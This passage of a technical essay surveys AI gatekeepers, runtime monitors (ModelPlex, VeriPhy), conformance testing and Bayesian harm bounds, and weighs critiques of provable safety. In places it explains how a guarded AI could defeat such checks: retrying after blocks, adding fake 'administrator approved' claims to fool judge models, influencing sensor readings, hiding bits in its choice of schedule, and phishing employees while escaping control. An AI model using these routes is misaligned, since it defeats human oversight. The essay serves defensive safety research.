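If ε is 1, the guaranteed horizon is about 32 steps when δ is 0.001 and 11 steps when δ is 0.01. Because δ is the model's largest error anywhere, one completely wrong prediction reduces the horizon to 2 steps, however accurate the model is on average.

### Behaviour unlike the test data

A gatekeeper's error rate can also rise without the guarded system searching for errors, if the system creates situations that were rare in the test data. Suppose the camera network over the robot's bench misses 0.5% of people who are standing and 20% of people who are crouching. If 1% of the people in the test images are crouching, the average miss rate is 0.7%. The robot then learns to work faster and drops more parts, so people spend 10% of their time crouching to pick them up. The miss rate rises to 2.5%, although the network detects people in each posture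 as well as before.

Scarbro and Mangal call this control-based shift. Their interval shield can cope with it if posture is part of the state.

Robots that train inside learned world models have the same problem. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a learned model with those on real robots for six task-policy pairs, before any training in the model, and found a correlation of 0.97. Predicted success rates can still be too high when they correlate closely with real ones. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line fitted to the baseline models' predictions implies a predicted success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds, because the models predicted successful grasps where the real grasps had failed.

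*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that as training changes the policy, its actions drift away from the data used to build the model, and the policy can earn rewards for successes that happen only in the model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise describes a fixed simulator as least reliable in the states that an updated policy reaches.

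Jiang and colleagues address this by collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining the model on it. They also start some imagined runs close to the difficult moments, so errors have less time to build up. With these and other changes, average success on three tasks with a real robot arm rose from 51% to 80%. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and reduces the reward for imagined sequences that a second network rates as unreliable. Average success in simulated tests rose from 49% to 64%. Imperfect models can therefore still be useful for training, but an error rate measured with the old policy may be wrong for the new one. A gatekeeper's designer would have to measure it again whenever the guarded system is retrained.

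### What an agent proposes after a block

The gatekeeper itself can change the guarded system's behaviour. Ray constructs a small example in which an agent's first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time and a low one otherwise. First proposals with a high score break the rules 80% of the time, and those with a low score 20% of the time. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second, which always gets a low score. The second proposal breaks the rules 60% of the time if the first had a high score, and 2% of the time if the first had a low score.

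In runs without a gate, the agent never makes a second proposal. An engineer who studied only those runs would conclude that a low score means a 20% risk, but after some blocks the risk is three times as high. To keep the chance of a violation at 5% per episode, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, while a gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86.

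Ray proves that ungated runs and classifier scores alone are not, in general, enough to determine the best achievable balance between safety and needless blocking. The attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present suggest this problem also arises in practice. Ray therefore asks anyone who reports a gate's performance to state whether the agent can see that it has been blocked, and to run the same tasks with and without the gate.

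Systems that keep learning adapt to the gatekeeper over a longer period. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an update to the shield effectively changed the agent's environment, and its rewards recovered as its policy adapted. Testing the agent immediately after such an update may not show how it will behave later.

### Can the system aim at the errors?

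A system gets no feedback on the gatekeeper's errors if it trains without the gatekeeper, makes one proposal and never learns the verdict. If the errors are also unrelated to its objective, the system cannot target them, and its chance of choosing a wrongly permitted plan stays at one in a thousand.

Few useful systems are so isolated. An assistant usually learns whether its payment went through, and it can try again. It can find a model error by learning only that an action passed and helped with the task, even if it doesn't know the verdict was a mistake. Thompson's search likewise worked from scores alone, without a description of the chip's physics. Designers can weaken this feedback by training the system without the gatekeeper and limiting retries, but the system then can't learn from its blocked proposals how to follow the rules.

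Some errors are also easy to trigger without feedback. Ray took 35 descriptions of forbidden actions and added to each a short claim, worded in advance, that an administrator had already approved the action. Of 11 language models acting as judges, eight then missed clearly more violations, and one went from missing 26% to missing 74%. An agent could include such a claim just because similar text often accompanies approved requests.

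Another reply comes from Pérez-Acle's simulations, in which short tests caught nearly all unsafe random programs. These programs typically committed their first violation within six steps. The programs that defeated the gatekeepers came from a generator that started with each gatekeeper's own code. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

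This is reassuring about accidents in randomly written programs, but an assistant writes programs to achieve a goal. Pérez-Acle cautions that a different mix of programs would give different error rates and that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave. Keeping the gatekeeper's code secret would make the generator's method harder to use but would not prevent selection through repeated attempts.

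The strongest protection is a model that permits no unsafe plan, because a search then has none to find. If nobody near the robot arm ever moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, and the gatekeeper's other premises are true, comparing a million paths does not help the system get an unsafe one approved. Reducing the average error rate achieves much less. If the system compares 5,000 plans and any wrongly permitted plan scores higher than the correctly permitted ones, halving the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 lowers the chance of choosing a wrongly permitted plan only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 500,000.

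## Testing and monitoring the model against the world

Designers can find out whether a model permits unsafe plans only by comparing the model with the real system. Before deployment, they compare it with recordings of the system in tests. During operation, they check whether each new reading is one the model allows.

### Widening a model until it contains the recordings

In a conformance test, engineers start the real system in a known state, give it a known series of commands and record its sensor readings. They compute the model's *reachable set* for each moment, which contains every reading the model allows after the same start and commands. If a recorded reading lies outside the set, the model rules out something that happened, so the engineers widen the model until the set contains it. A model whose sets would contain the system's behaviour in every possible test is *reachset-conformant*.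 According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this property is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from the model to the system, but engineers can check it only for the recordings they have.

A model that is too wide makes the gatekeeper block useful actions. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the tightest model that fits the data. It starts with a model that makes a single prediction and adds unknown disturbances to its equations. It then uses linear programming to find the disturbance ranges that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recording.

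Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, applied this approach to robot arms that strike a surface. Two arms each hit a wooden board five times at each of seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second, with 2,000 measurements per run. Tang and Althoff built a model from ten recordings of the first arm, five at 0.1 metres per second and five at 0.2. The model's reachable sets contained every measurement from the runs at three speeds in between, which were not used to build the model.

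The model failed at 0.25 metres per second, above the arm's intended maximum of 0.2, because the impact tilted the arm's mounting and the model did not allow for that. Adding a single recording at this speed widened the model enough to contain the other runs at 0.25 and those at 0.225. But it also increased the model's allowance for error in the measured contact force from 154 to 240 newtons in either direction. Proving that the force stays below 300 newtons would be much harder with the wider model.

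Tang and Althoff also added one recording of the second arm to the ten of the first. The resulting model contained most of the second arm's measurements, but at 0.1 metres per second the arm's position went outside the model's bounds by up to 0.2 millimetres for a twentieth of a second. The error was tiny, but that speed is within the arm's normal range.

### How many recordings are enough

Lützow and colleagues give a formula for how far engineers can trust a model that fits all its recordings. If they fit p parameters to n tests, the probability that a new test stays entirely within the model's reachable sets is, on average, at least

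1 − p/(n + 1).

They demonstrated the method on a car brake, using eight recordings of braking from 100 kilometres per hour in conditions that included a wet disc and a corroded one. A model calibrated on six of the recordings also contained the other two. But the model had six adjustable ranges, and with six tests the formula gives a guarantee of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A guarantee of 99% would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee, and that the tests should also vary the command, since all eight used the same brake pressure.

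Like conformal prediction, the formula requires the new case to be exchangeable with the tests. A guarded system that searches for profitable plans breaks this assumption because it selects the new cases. Even after 599 tests, the 99% figure applies only to cases like those tested.

Changes to the system also make old recordings less relevant. When the researchers doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, pressure rose faster, and a new recording left the old reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They widened the model to contain it. Until engineers have recordings of a changed system, they can only add a margin based on judgement, with no statistical guarantee. Software tools pose the same problem. A designer can run a weather tool in a sandbox and confirm that it changes only what it should, but the company that hosts the tool may replace it the next day.

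Engineers can test the parts of a system separately. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a robot arm, one team could test the brakes and another the position sensors. The combined model is usually looser than one calibrated on the whole system, as it was for the brake.

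### ModelPlex

Tests before deployment cannot reveal that a brake will wear out or that someone will run towards the robot next year. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the view that every model deviates from the real world, and describes a way to check during operation whether a safety proof still applies. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the need for such a check with a proof about a bouncing ball. Renaming the proof's file "car" would not make any car safer, because the model in it still describes a ball.

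Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, set out the logic of the method, which has three steps:

1. Before deployment, engineers prove that every run of the model from an acceptable starting state is safe.
2. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X derives an arithmetic condition on two states, old and new. If the condition is true, the model contains a step from the old state to the new one.
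3. During operation, a runtime monitor puts measured values into the condition. If it is true, the real step is one of the steps that the proof covers, so the new state is safe.

The prover does the slow work in advance, including all the reasoning about differential equations, so the monitor only has to do simple arithmetic. The third step cannot be completed in advance because it needs measurements that do not exist yet.

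*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot driving along a corridor. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the robot's top speed and ε the longest time between decisions. The robot is slow enough for the model to treat stopping as instantaneous. If d ≥ εV, the robot may choose any speed up to V. Otherwise it has to stop.

The obstacles in that model stand still. If an obstacle can also move at up to W metres per second, the robot needs a distance of

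d ≥ ε(V + W).

Safety here means that the robot never touches anything while moving, since a person can always walk into a stopped robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* calls this passive safety and also proves a stricter version, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop.

Suppose V is 1 metre per second, W is 1.6 metres per second and ε is 0.1 seconds. The gap can then shrink by at most 0.26 metres between decisions. If the robot drives only when the gap is at least 0.26 metres, then in every step the model allows, it reaches its next decision without a collision and can check the distance again.

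The monitor's condition has two parts. Before the robot carries out a proposed speed v, the monitor checks that v is zero, or that d is at least 0.26 and v is between 0 and 1. After t seconds, it reads the new distance d⁺ and checks that t is at most 0.1 and that

|d⁺ − d + vt| ≤ 1.6t.

The left side is the distance the obstacle must have moved to explain the readings, so this part checks that the obstacle is no faster than the proof assumes. If the robot is 2 metres away and drives towards the obstacle at 1 metre per second for 0.1 seconds, the model allows any new distance from 1.74 to 2.06 metres. A reading of 1.80 metres is within this range, so the proof covers the step. If the reading is 1.65 metres, the proof doesn't cover the step, because the obstacle would have had to approach at 2.5 metres per second, which is faster than the proof assumes.

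A mismatch means the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. Platzer's model assumes the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed at each bounce, so the monitor would raise an alarm every time, even though the ball would stay below its starting height. The engineers would then know to correct the model.

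### Before the command and after it

If a proposed command fails the check, the gatekeeper can discard it before it has any physical effect. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that replacing the command with a fallback the model allows keeps the system in its invariant set, as long as the machine and its surroundings then behave as modelled.

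The safety guarantee is weaker when a mismatch with the model appears only in the readings taken after a command. The proof then establishes only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the last state that matched the model, but that moment has passed by the time the monitor detects the mismatch.

Suppose the robot is 0.30 metres from an obstacle. That is more than the 0.26 metres the rule requires, so the monitor lets it drive at 1 metre per second. If the obstacle approaches at 2.5 metres per second, the two collide after 0.086 seconds, before the next reading. The monitor detects that the obstacle was too fast only after the collision. If the same thing happened at 2 metres, the robot would still have 1.65 metres left at the next reading and could stop in time. Taking readings every 0.02 seconds while keeping the 0.26-metre rule would also help, because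 the monitor would detect the fast obstacle while it was still 0.23 metres away.

A payment gate can check a proposed transfer against its own log before sending it, and later compare the log with the bank's statement. If the log contains one £700 payment to a plumber and the statement contains two, the gate can block further payments, but it cannot recover the extra £700.

### Noisy readings and slow drift

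With imperfect sensors, two successive readings rarely match a step of the model exactly, so the monitor has to allow for error. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor checks whether the model contains a step between *some* pair of possible true values close enough to the two readings. Because this check is more lenient, the proof done in advance has to be stricter, and the controller must choose commands that are safe for *every* true value consistent with a reading.

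If the robot's distance readings can each be wrong by up to 0.03 metres, the monitor has to accept new readings from 1.68 to 2.12 metres instead of 1.74 to 2.06. An obstacle that approaches at 2.2 metres per second can then escape detection in a single step. The controller's extra margin is meant to keep the robot safe despite this.

The monitor also checks assumptions about actuators. For example, a car's wheels may slip, and the controller cannot measure the slip directly, so the monitor checks whether some amount of slip within the assumed range would explain the car's measured movement.

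A monitor that compares only successive pairs of readings can miss a slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with an aircraft measuring another aircraft's speed, which is constant in the model. Suppose the sensor is accurate to within 10 metres per second and reads 50, 62 and then 74. Successive readings of a constant speed can differ by up to 20, so both pairs pass. But the first reading means the true speed is between 40 and 60, and the third means it is between 64 and 84, so no constant speed fits all three.

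The remedy is for the monitor to carry forward the range of possible true values. After the second reading, this range is 52 to 60. The third reading leaves no possible value, so the monitor raises an alarm. It needs to store only the current range, not the whole history.

In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, results varied by task. For a water tank, 6% of the steps that the monitor passed should have raised an alarm, and 7% of the acceptable steps raised a false alarm. Noise also makes the conditions that the monitors check much longer. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the condition had almost 11,000 arithmetic and logical operators, and the software took about half an hour to derive it. The software does this before deployment, so the robot only has to evaluate the condition.

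### From a formula to a running robot

A condition that is correct for exact numbers can give the wrong answer on a computer that rounds them. VeriPhy prevents this by translating a proved model into machine code, with a proof for each stage. The code represents each number as an interval that contains the exact value. If rounding leaves it unclear whether the robot has the required distance, the robot uses the fallback.

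The resulting program runs both parts of the monitor's check in a loop. It switches to the fallback when the untrusted controller makes a bad proposal. If a reading does not fit the model, the program signals an error, because the proof no longer covers what happens next.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the generated controller and monitors on an off-the-shelf robot. They report that treating its stops as instantaneous was realistic because it drove slowly relative to its braking power. A faster robot would need a model that includes its braking distance. They also list what their chain of proofs still takes on trust:

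- The cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code, are sound, and the definitions copied from one to the other are accurate.
- A hand-written program reads the proofs correctly.
- The software that solves arithmetic problems gives correct answers.
- The untrusted controller cannot alter the gatekeeper's memory.

An isolating kernel such as seL4 could support the last of these, subject to that kernel's own assumptions about hardware.

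*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) uses VeriPhy for a robot that drives through a series of points. The model assumes that the robot follows simple curves to within a fixed tolerance. In a realistic simulator, this tolerance was enough for the monitors to work with several controllers. The guarantee holds only if the physical assumptions are true and the robot is given a collision-free plan, so it doesn't protect a robot whose planned route goes through a wall missing from its map.

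### Growing more cautious after prediction errors

ModelPlex needs a model written as equations and logical rules. Many robots instead use a learned world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) presents a filter that uses such a model and becomes more cautious when the model's predictions turn out to be wrong.

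After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted list and the one computed from the new camera images. It uses these errors to choose a radius around its next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety score, and permits the proposed action only if that score is above a threshold.

The filter adapts the radius as the robot works by setting it at a percentile of past errors. In the reported experiments, the percentile started at the 80th, rose by 4 points whenever an error exceeded the radius, and otherwise fell by 1. The aim was for the error to exceed the radius in 20% of steps. A cap, calculated from earlier test runs, keeps the filter from considering states too unusual to occur.

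Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used for a simulated robot arm, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

30% + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95%, where 17/T is a fraction. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47%. For the real robot they used looser settings, which raise the 30% to 45% and lower the probability to 75%.

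This guarantee is much weaker than a proof of safety. It limits only prediction errors, and the safety score also comes from a learned network that may be wrong. The theorem requires the new run to be exchangeable with the earlier test runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

The new filter prevented failures that other filters missed. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model expected. An existing filter that relies on disagreement among several learned predictors did not react, because the predictors all made the same mistake. A second existing filter compares the safety score with a target computed from the model's own predictions, and the two agreed although both were wrong. The car crashed with each of these filters. With the new filter,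 the prediction error rose sharply in the slippery area, and the car steered away from the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally succeeded and some failed. When the filters received camera images that were ten steps old, the best competing filter rescued half as many of the failed throws as the new filter. Because the movements were recorded, the test did not show how a robot that keeps choosing its own actions would respond to the filter.

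In a simulation where it did choose them, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the timing of the model or its images, the new filter had the highest success rate. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures, but mainly because it often stalled the arm. The new filter was slower, taking about 40 milliseconds per decision compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but still fast enough for an arm that makes 15 decisions a second.

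The filter detects a problem only after an error has occurred, so if the slippery area had begun right beside the obstacle, the car might have hit it before the radius could grow.

### Departures that a monitor misses

A monitor compares only the quantities it measures. If a robot arm pulls down a lamp that is not in the model, all the readings can still match the model's predictions. A payment gate that checks its own log will not detect a transfer made through a channel it does not control, but comparing the log with the bank's statement might reveal it.

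False readings can also match the model. Suppose the corridor robot's distance sensor freezes at 2 metres while the robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second. After 0.1 seconds the model allows any distance from 1.74 to 2.06 metres, so a reading of 2 metres passes, as it would if an obstacle were backing away at the robot's speed. The robot passes 20 checks and hits the wall after two seconds. Mitsch and Platzer exclude such cases by assuming that the sensors work within their stated error, and suggest combining several sensors to detect faults. A guarded system that can influence the readings could cause the same problem deliberately.

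If the model had treated obstacles as stationary, the monitor would have predicted a reading of 1.90 metres and detected the frozen sensor at once, even with an error of 0.03 metres in each reading. But that model would be wrong about people, who move. Widening a model makes it more likely to include what really happens, but also makes the monitor accept more false readings. Designers who widen a model after a conformance test therefore need to recheck which sensor faults the monitor can still detect.

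A monitor also cannot test a fallback that the machine has not used yet. In the earlier example, a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second on a wet road, but its gatekeeper assumes a dry one. While the car holds its speed, it moves the same way on both surfaces, so every step matches the model. The gatekeeper starts to brake 40 metres from the wall. Only then can the monitor detect that the car is slowing down too little, and the car still hits the wall at almost 13 metres per second.

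Testing the brakes gently during the drive would not necessarily show how hard the car can brake. The car can slow by 1 metre per second squared on either a wet or a dry road, so light braking gives the same readings on both. Measuring the limit requires braking hard, which is inconvenient and can be dangerous with another car close behind.

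## Whether an adequate model can be built

An adequate model must allow everything that can really happen and still rule out enough other possibilities for the gatekeeper to permit useful actions. Tests and runtime monitors can reveal that a model is wrong, but researchers disagree about whether designers can build an adequate one outside a few well-understood settings.

### The objections

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only shifts the problem, because a designer who proves an AI system safe in the model must still convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather designers spent that effort on threat modelling, which means listing the harms they fear and asking directly why each would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs, and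 supports formal verification as one method among several.

Another objection in the talk is that neural networks are far too large to verify. This matters if the gatekeeper itself relies on a large network, but not if only the guarded system does, because the gatekeeper's proof does not depend on how that system works.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) begins with an example from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not a faulty transistor or the physics of the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

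Dickson thinks many of the harms that people fear from AI are infeasible to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. A simulation of a person would also need a starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that level of detail would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks. For misinformation, the modeller wouldn't know whose mind to simulate, because a chatbot's reply might end up in a private email or a political speech.

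Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but doubts that it will soon help with modelling, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. Ammann, in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, is much more hopeful about AI's help but sees a similar difficulty remaining. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

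### DNA synthesis

Both critics use the example of machines that make DNA to order. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro has since explained that the proposal was narrower. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper would check each order against the list. This gatekeeper needs no model of the human body, just as an assistant's gate needs no model of people to check recipients against an approved list. No proof covers the board's judgement of which sequences are safe, and researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for the board to approve it. A comment published with Dickson's essay mentions another narrow goal, a machine that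 provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

Ammann has suggested a way to judge new sequences without simulating a body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a program could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. It would reject any sequence that might help the virus get in. The test is deliberately too strict and would block some useful gene therapies.

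The check is far more practical than simulating 36 trillion cells, though still beyond current methods. But it covers only harm that begins with a virus entering a cell. Dickson points out that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A model that leaves out this route does not over-approximate the ways DNA can harm people, however cautious it is about viruses.

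### Human psychology

Ammann has described gatekeepers as a way to use AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A sceptic asked in reply how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

The robot arm's gatekeeper can rely on a limit on how fast people can move, but nobody has found a comparable limit on how much a message can change what a person believes or does.

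Ammann considers chatbots a poor fit for the approach because natural language is too open-ended, and does not claim to have a solution for conversation. The approach suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where the behaviour of many individuals averages out. Ammann's remedy for manipulation is to leave the AI almost no choice about what it communicates. If a proof shows that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit.

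Suppose an AI plans a warehouse's deliveries and 1,000 schedules satisfy the specification. The AI could send a hidden message of almost 10 bits through its choice of schedule. The designer could instead require the cheapest schedule and add a rule for breaking ties, so that only one schedule qualifies. The verifier then has to rule out every cheaper schedule, which may be much harder than checking that one schedule is acceptable. The method would also remove most of the AI's usefulness for advice or explanation, where many wordings would be equally good.

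### Putting uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and replied that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This partly answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, since the robot arm's gatekeeper needs a person's position and top speed but not a map of their brain.

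An approximation can be useful without being sound. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers had trouble modelling the soft rubber of the bat, so they represented it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no proven limit on its error.

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues also allows for errors in the model itself. If the chance of an error at each step, ε, is 0.0001, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

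These figures assume that ε limits the chance of an error at the next step after every error-free history, because the formula multiplies the chances of getting through each step. The errors don't have to be independent. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which can be much weaker.

| Steps, with ε = 0.0001 | Limit holds after every error-free history | Limit holds only for each step on its own |
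|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0% |

The probability that a model holds for a whole run can be zero even when the model is very likely to hold at each step. Suppose a controller's clock skips exactly once in every run of 10,000 steps, at a random step, and the model does not allow for skips. The chance of a skip at any particular step is 1 in 10,000, but every run includes one.

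Many model errors also last, and a rate per step describes these badly. If there is a 1% chance that a road is more slippery all day than the model assumes, the model has a 99% chance of being right about the road, whether the car makes ten decisions or a million. Using that 1% as the per-step rate ε would reduce the guarantee to almost nothing after 1,000 steps. A better calculation counts lasting errors once. If p is the chance of a lasting error and ε covers the rest, the guarantee over n steps is (1 − p)(1 − ε)ⁿ. With a p of 1%, an ε of one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is about 98%.

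The designer also needs evidence for ε. Suppose each step has the same independent chance of a model error, in testing and in operation. To be 95% confident of a 99% chance of no error over some period, the designer needs tests that run about 300 times as long without a model error. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take 17 minutes, so the tests take three and a half days. A one-year guarantee would take about 300 years of testing. These figures hold only if the guarded system does not seek out the model's errors, since ε has to cover the actions the system chooses.

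Ammann proposes guarantees that cover short periods instead of long ones. The system runs for a limited time and then stops or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each guarantee is stronger, but a hundred periods of 100 steps still add up to 10,000 steps. Renewal reduces the total risk only if the designer uses the pauses to find and correct errors, for example by measuring the brakes.

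### Predictable to the AI and predictable to the designer

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would have to predict the effects of its actions reliably to carry out a complicated plan for escaping human control. If an AI can do that, they reason, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic for any model to work. But the designer's task is harder than the AI's, because the gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, while the AI needs only one plan that works and can choose one whose effects are easy to predict.

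A plan can also be reliable without reliable predictions about each person it involves. Suppose an AI sends a deceptive email to 10,000 employees, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of replying with a password. The AI cannot predict who will reply, but the chance that at least one person does is over 99.99%. A designer who knew the 0.1% figure could make the same calculation and block the emails, but one who had not thought of deceptive emails would have no reason to put that figure in the model.

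An AI can also adjust its plan as it goes, much as a chess player can win without predicting the opponent's moves. The gatekeeper can reassess at every step too, but it has to recognise an irreversible step before permitting it.

Even if the AI has an accurate model, people may be unable to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems write models as readable programs for experts to audit. Auditors can check what such a program contains but may not notice an effect it leaves out, especially if the AI knows more about the subject than they do.

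The argument does not cover accidents, because causing one requires no ability to predict. For example, an assistant can delete the wrong files without any plan.

### Assumptions behind every method

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes these assumptions explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

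Stated assumptions are easier to check, as with the X-31 planners' assumption about icing, but some methods need much weaker assumptions than others. A factory that puts a robot arm behind a locked fence needs to know the arm's reach and the fence's strength, but almost nothing about how people move. The fence also prevents the arm from doing some tasks, such as handing a part to a worker. Designers can often choose between improving the model and restricting the system's actions until a simpler model is enough.

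People also gain confidence in some things without modeling them in detail. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a medicine meets safety standards before selling it. Regulators rely largely on clinical trials, not on a proof about the human body. Trials also rest on assumptions, mainly that future patients will resemble the people in the trial. That assumption is reasonable for a medicine, which has no influence over who takes it, but weaker for an AI system that selects its own actions.

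Omohundro replies to the critics that a proof may not make safety easy, but a complex system without one is probably unsafe, because a powerful AI will find whatever weaknesses exist. Tegmark and Omohundro support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

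This reasoning works for a computer program whose axioms describe the machine completely. In the physical world, a proof may be missing only because the axioms are incomplete. If the axioms for the robot arm set no limit on how fast people move, nobody can prove the arm safe, because the axioms allow a person to run into it at 100 metres per second, which no real person can do. The designer needs to add a premise limiting human speed, which logic alone cannot establish.

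### Bounding harm across many models

A gatekeeper can also consider many candidate models instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' risk estimates might obscure the correct one. Using the highest estimate avoids this but allows even the least plausible theory to block any action. They propose using the highest estimate among the theories that are still reasonably probable.

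The gatekeeper gives each theory a starting probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. It blocks an action if the risk of harm is above a threshold under any theory it has kept.

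| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

If α is 0.01, the gatekeeper keeps theories A and B and drops C. The higher of the two remaining risk estimates is 2%, so a gatekeeper with a threshold of 1% blocks the action. The average risk across all three theories, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.35%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would permit it.

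Let p be the starting probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. The theorem is that if α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's true risk ever exceeds the highest risk that any kept theory assigns to it. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, the gatekeeper keeps the theory. The observations do not have to be independent, so the theorem also applies when an agent's own actions determine what it observes.

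The true theory must be among the candidates and start with a probability above zero. If every candidate leaves out the lamp cable on the robot's bench, they can all predict that a movement is safe, and the robot's arm can still pull the lamp onto someone's foot. More data may not help. With independent observations, probability concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth overall, and a theory that is right about nearly every movement may still be wrong about the rare one that causes harm. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to avoid needing one theory that describes everything correctly.

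The method was tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden pattern determines which features pay. Pulling a lever gives a reward equal to the number of its features that pay, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. Each setting was tested in 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

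When α was close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as a gatekeeper that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem guarantees the bound with 95% probability only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if α is above 1/1,024. It therefore applies only when α is close to 0, where the gatekeeper allows few actions and there is little reward.

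The true pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment could not show what happens when it is missing. The experiment also showed that limiting the risk of each action may not be enough. Even a gatekeeper given the true pattern allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

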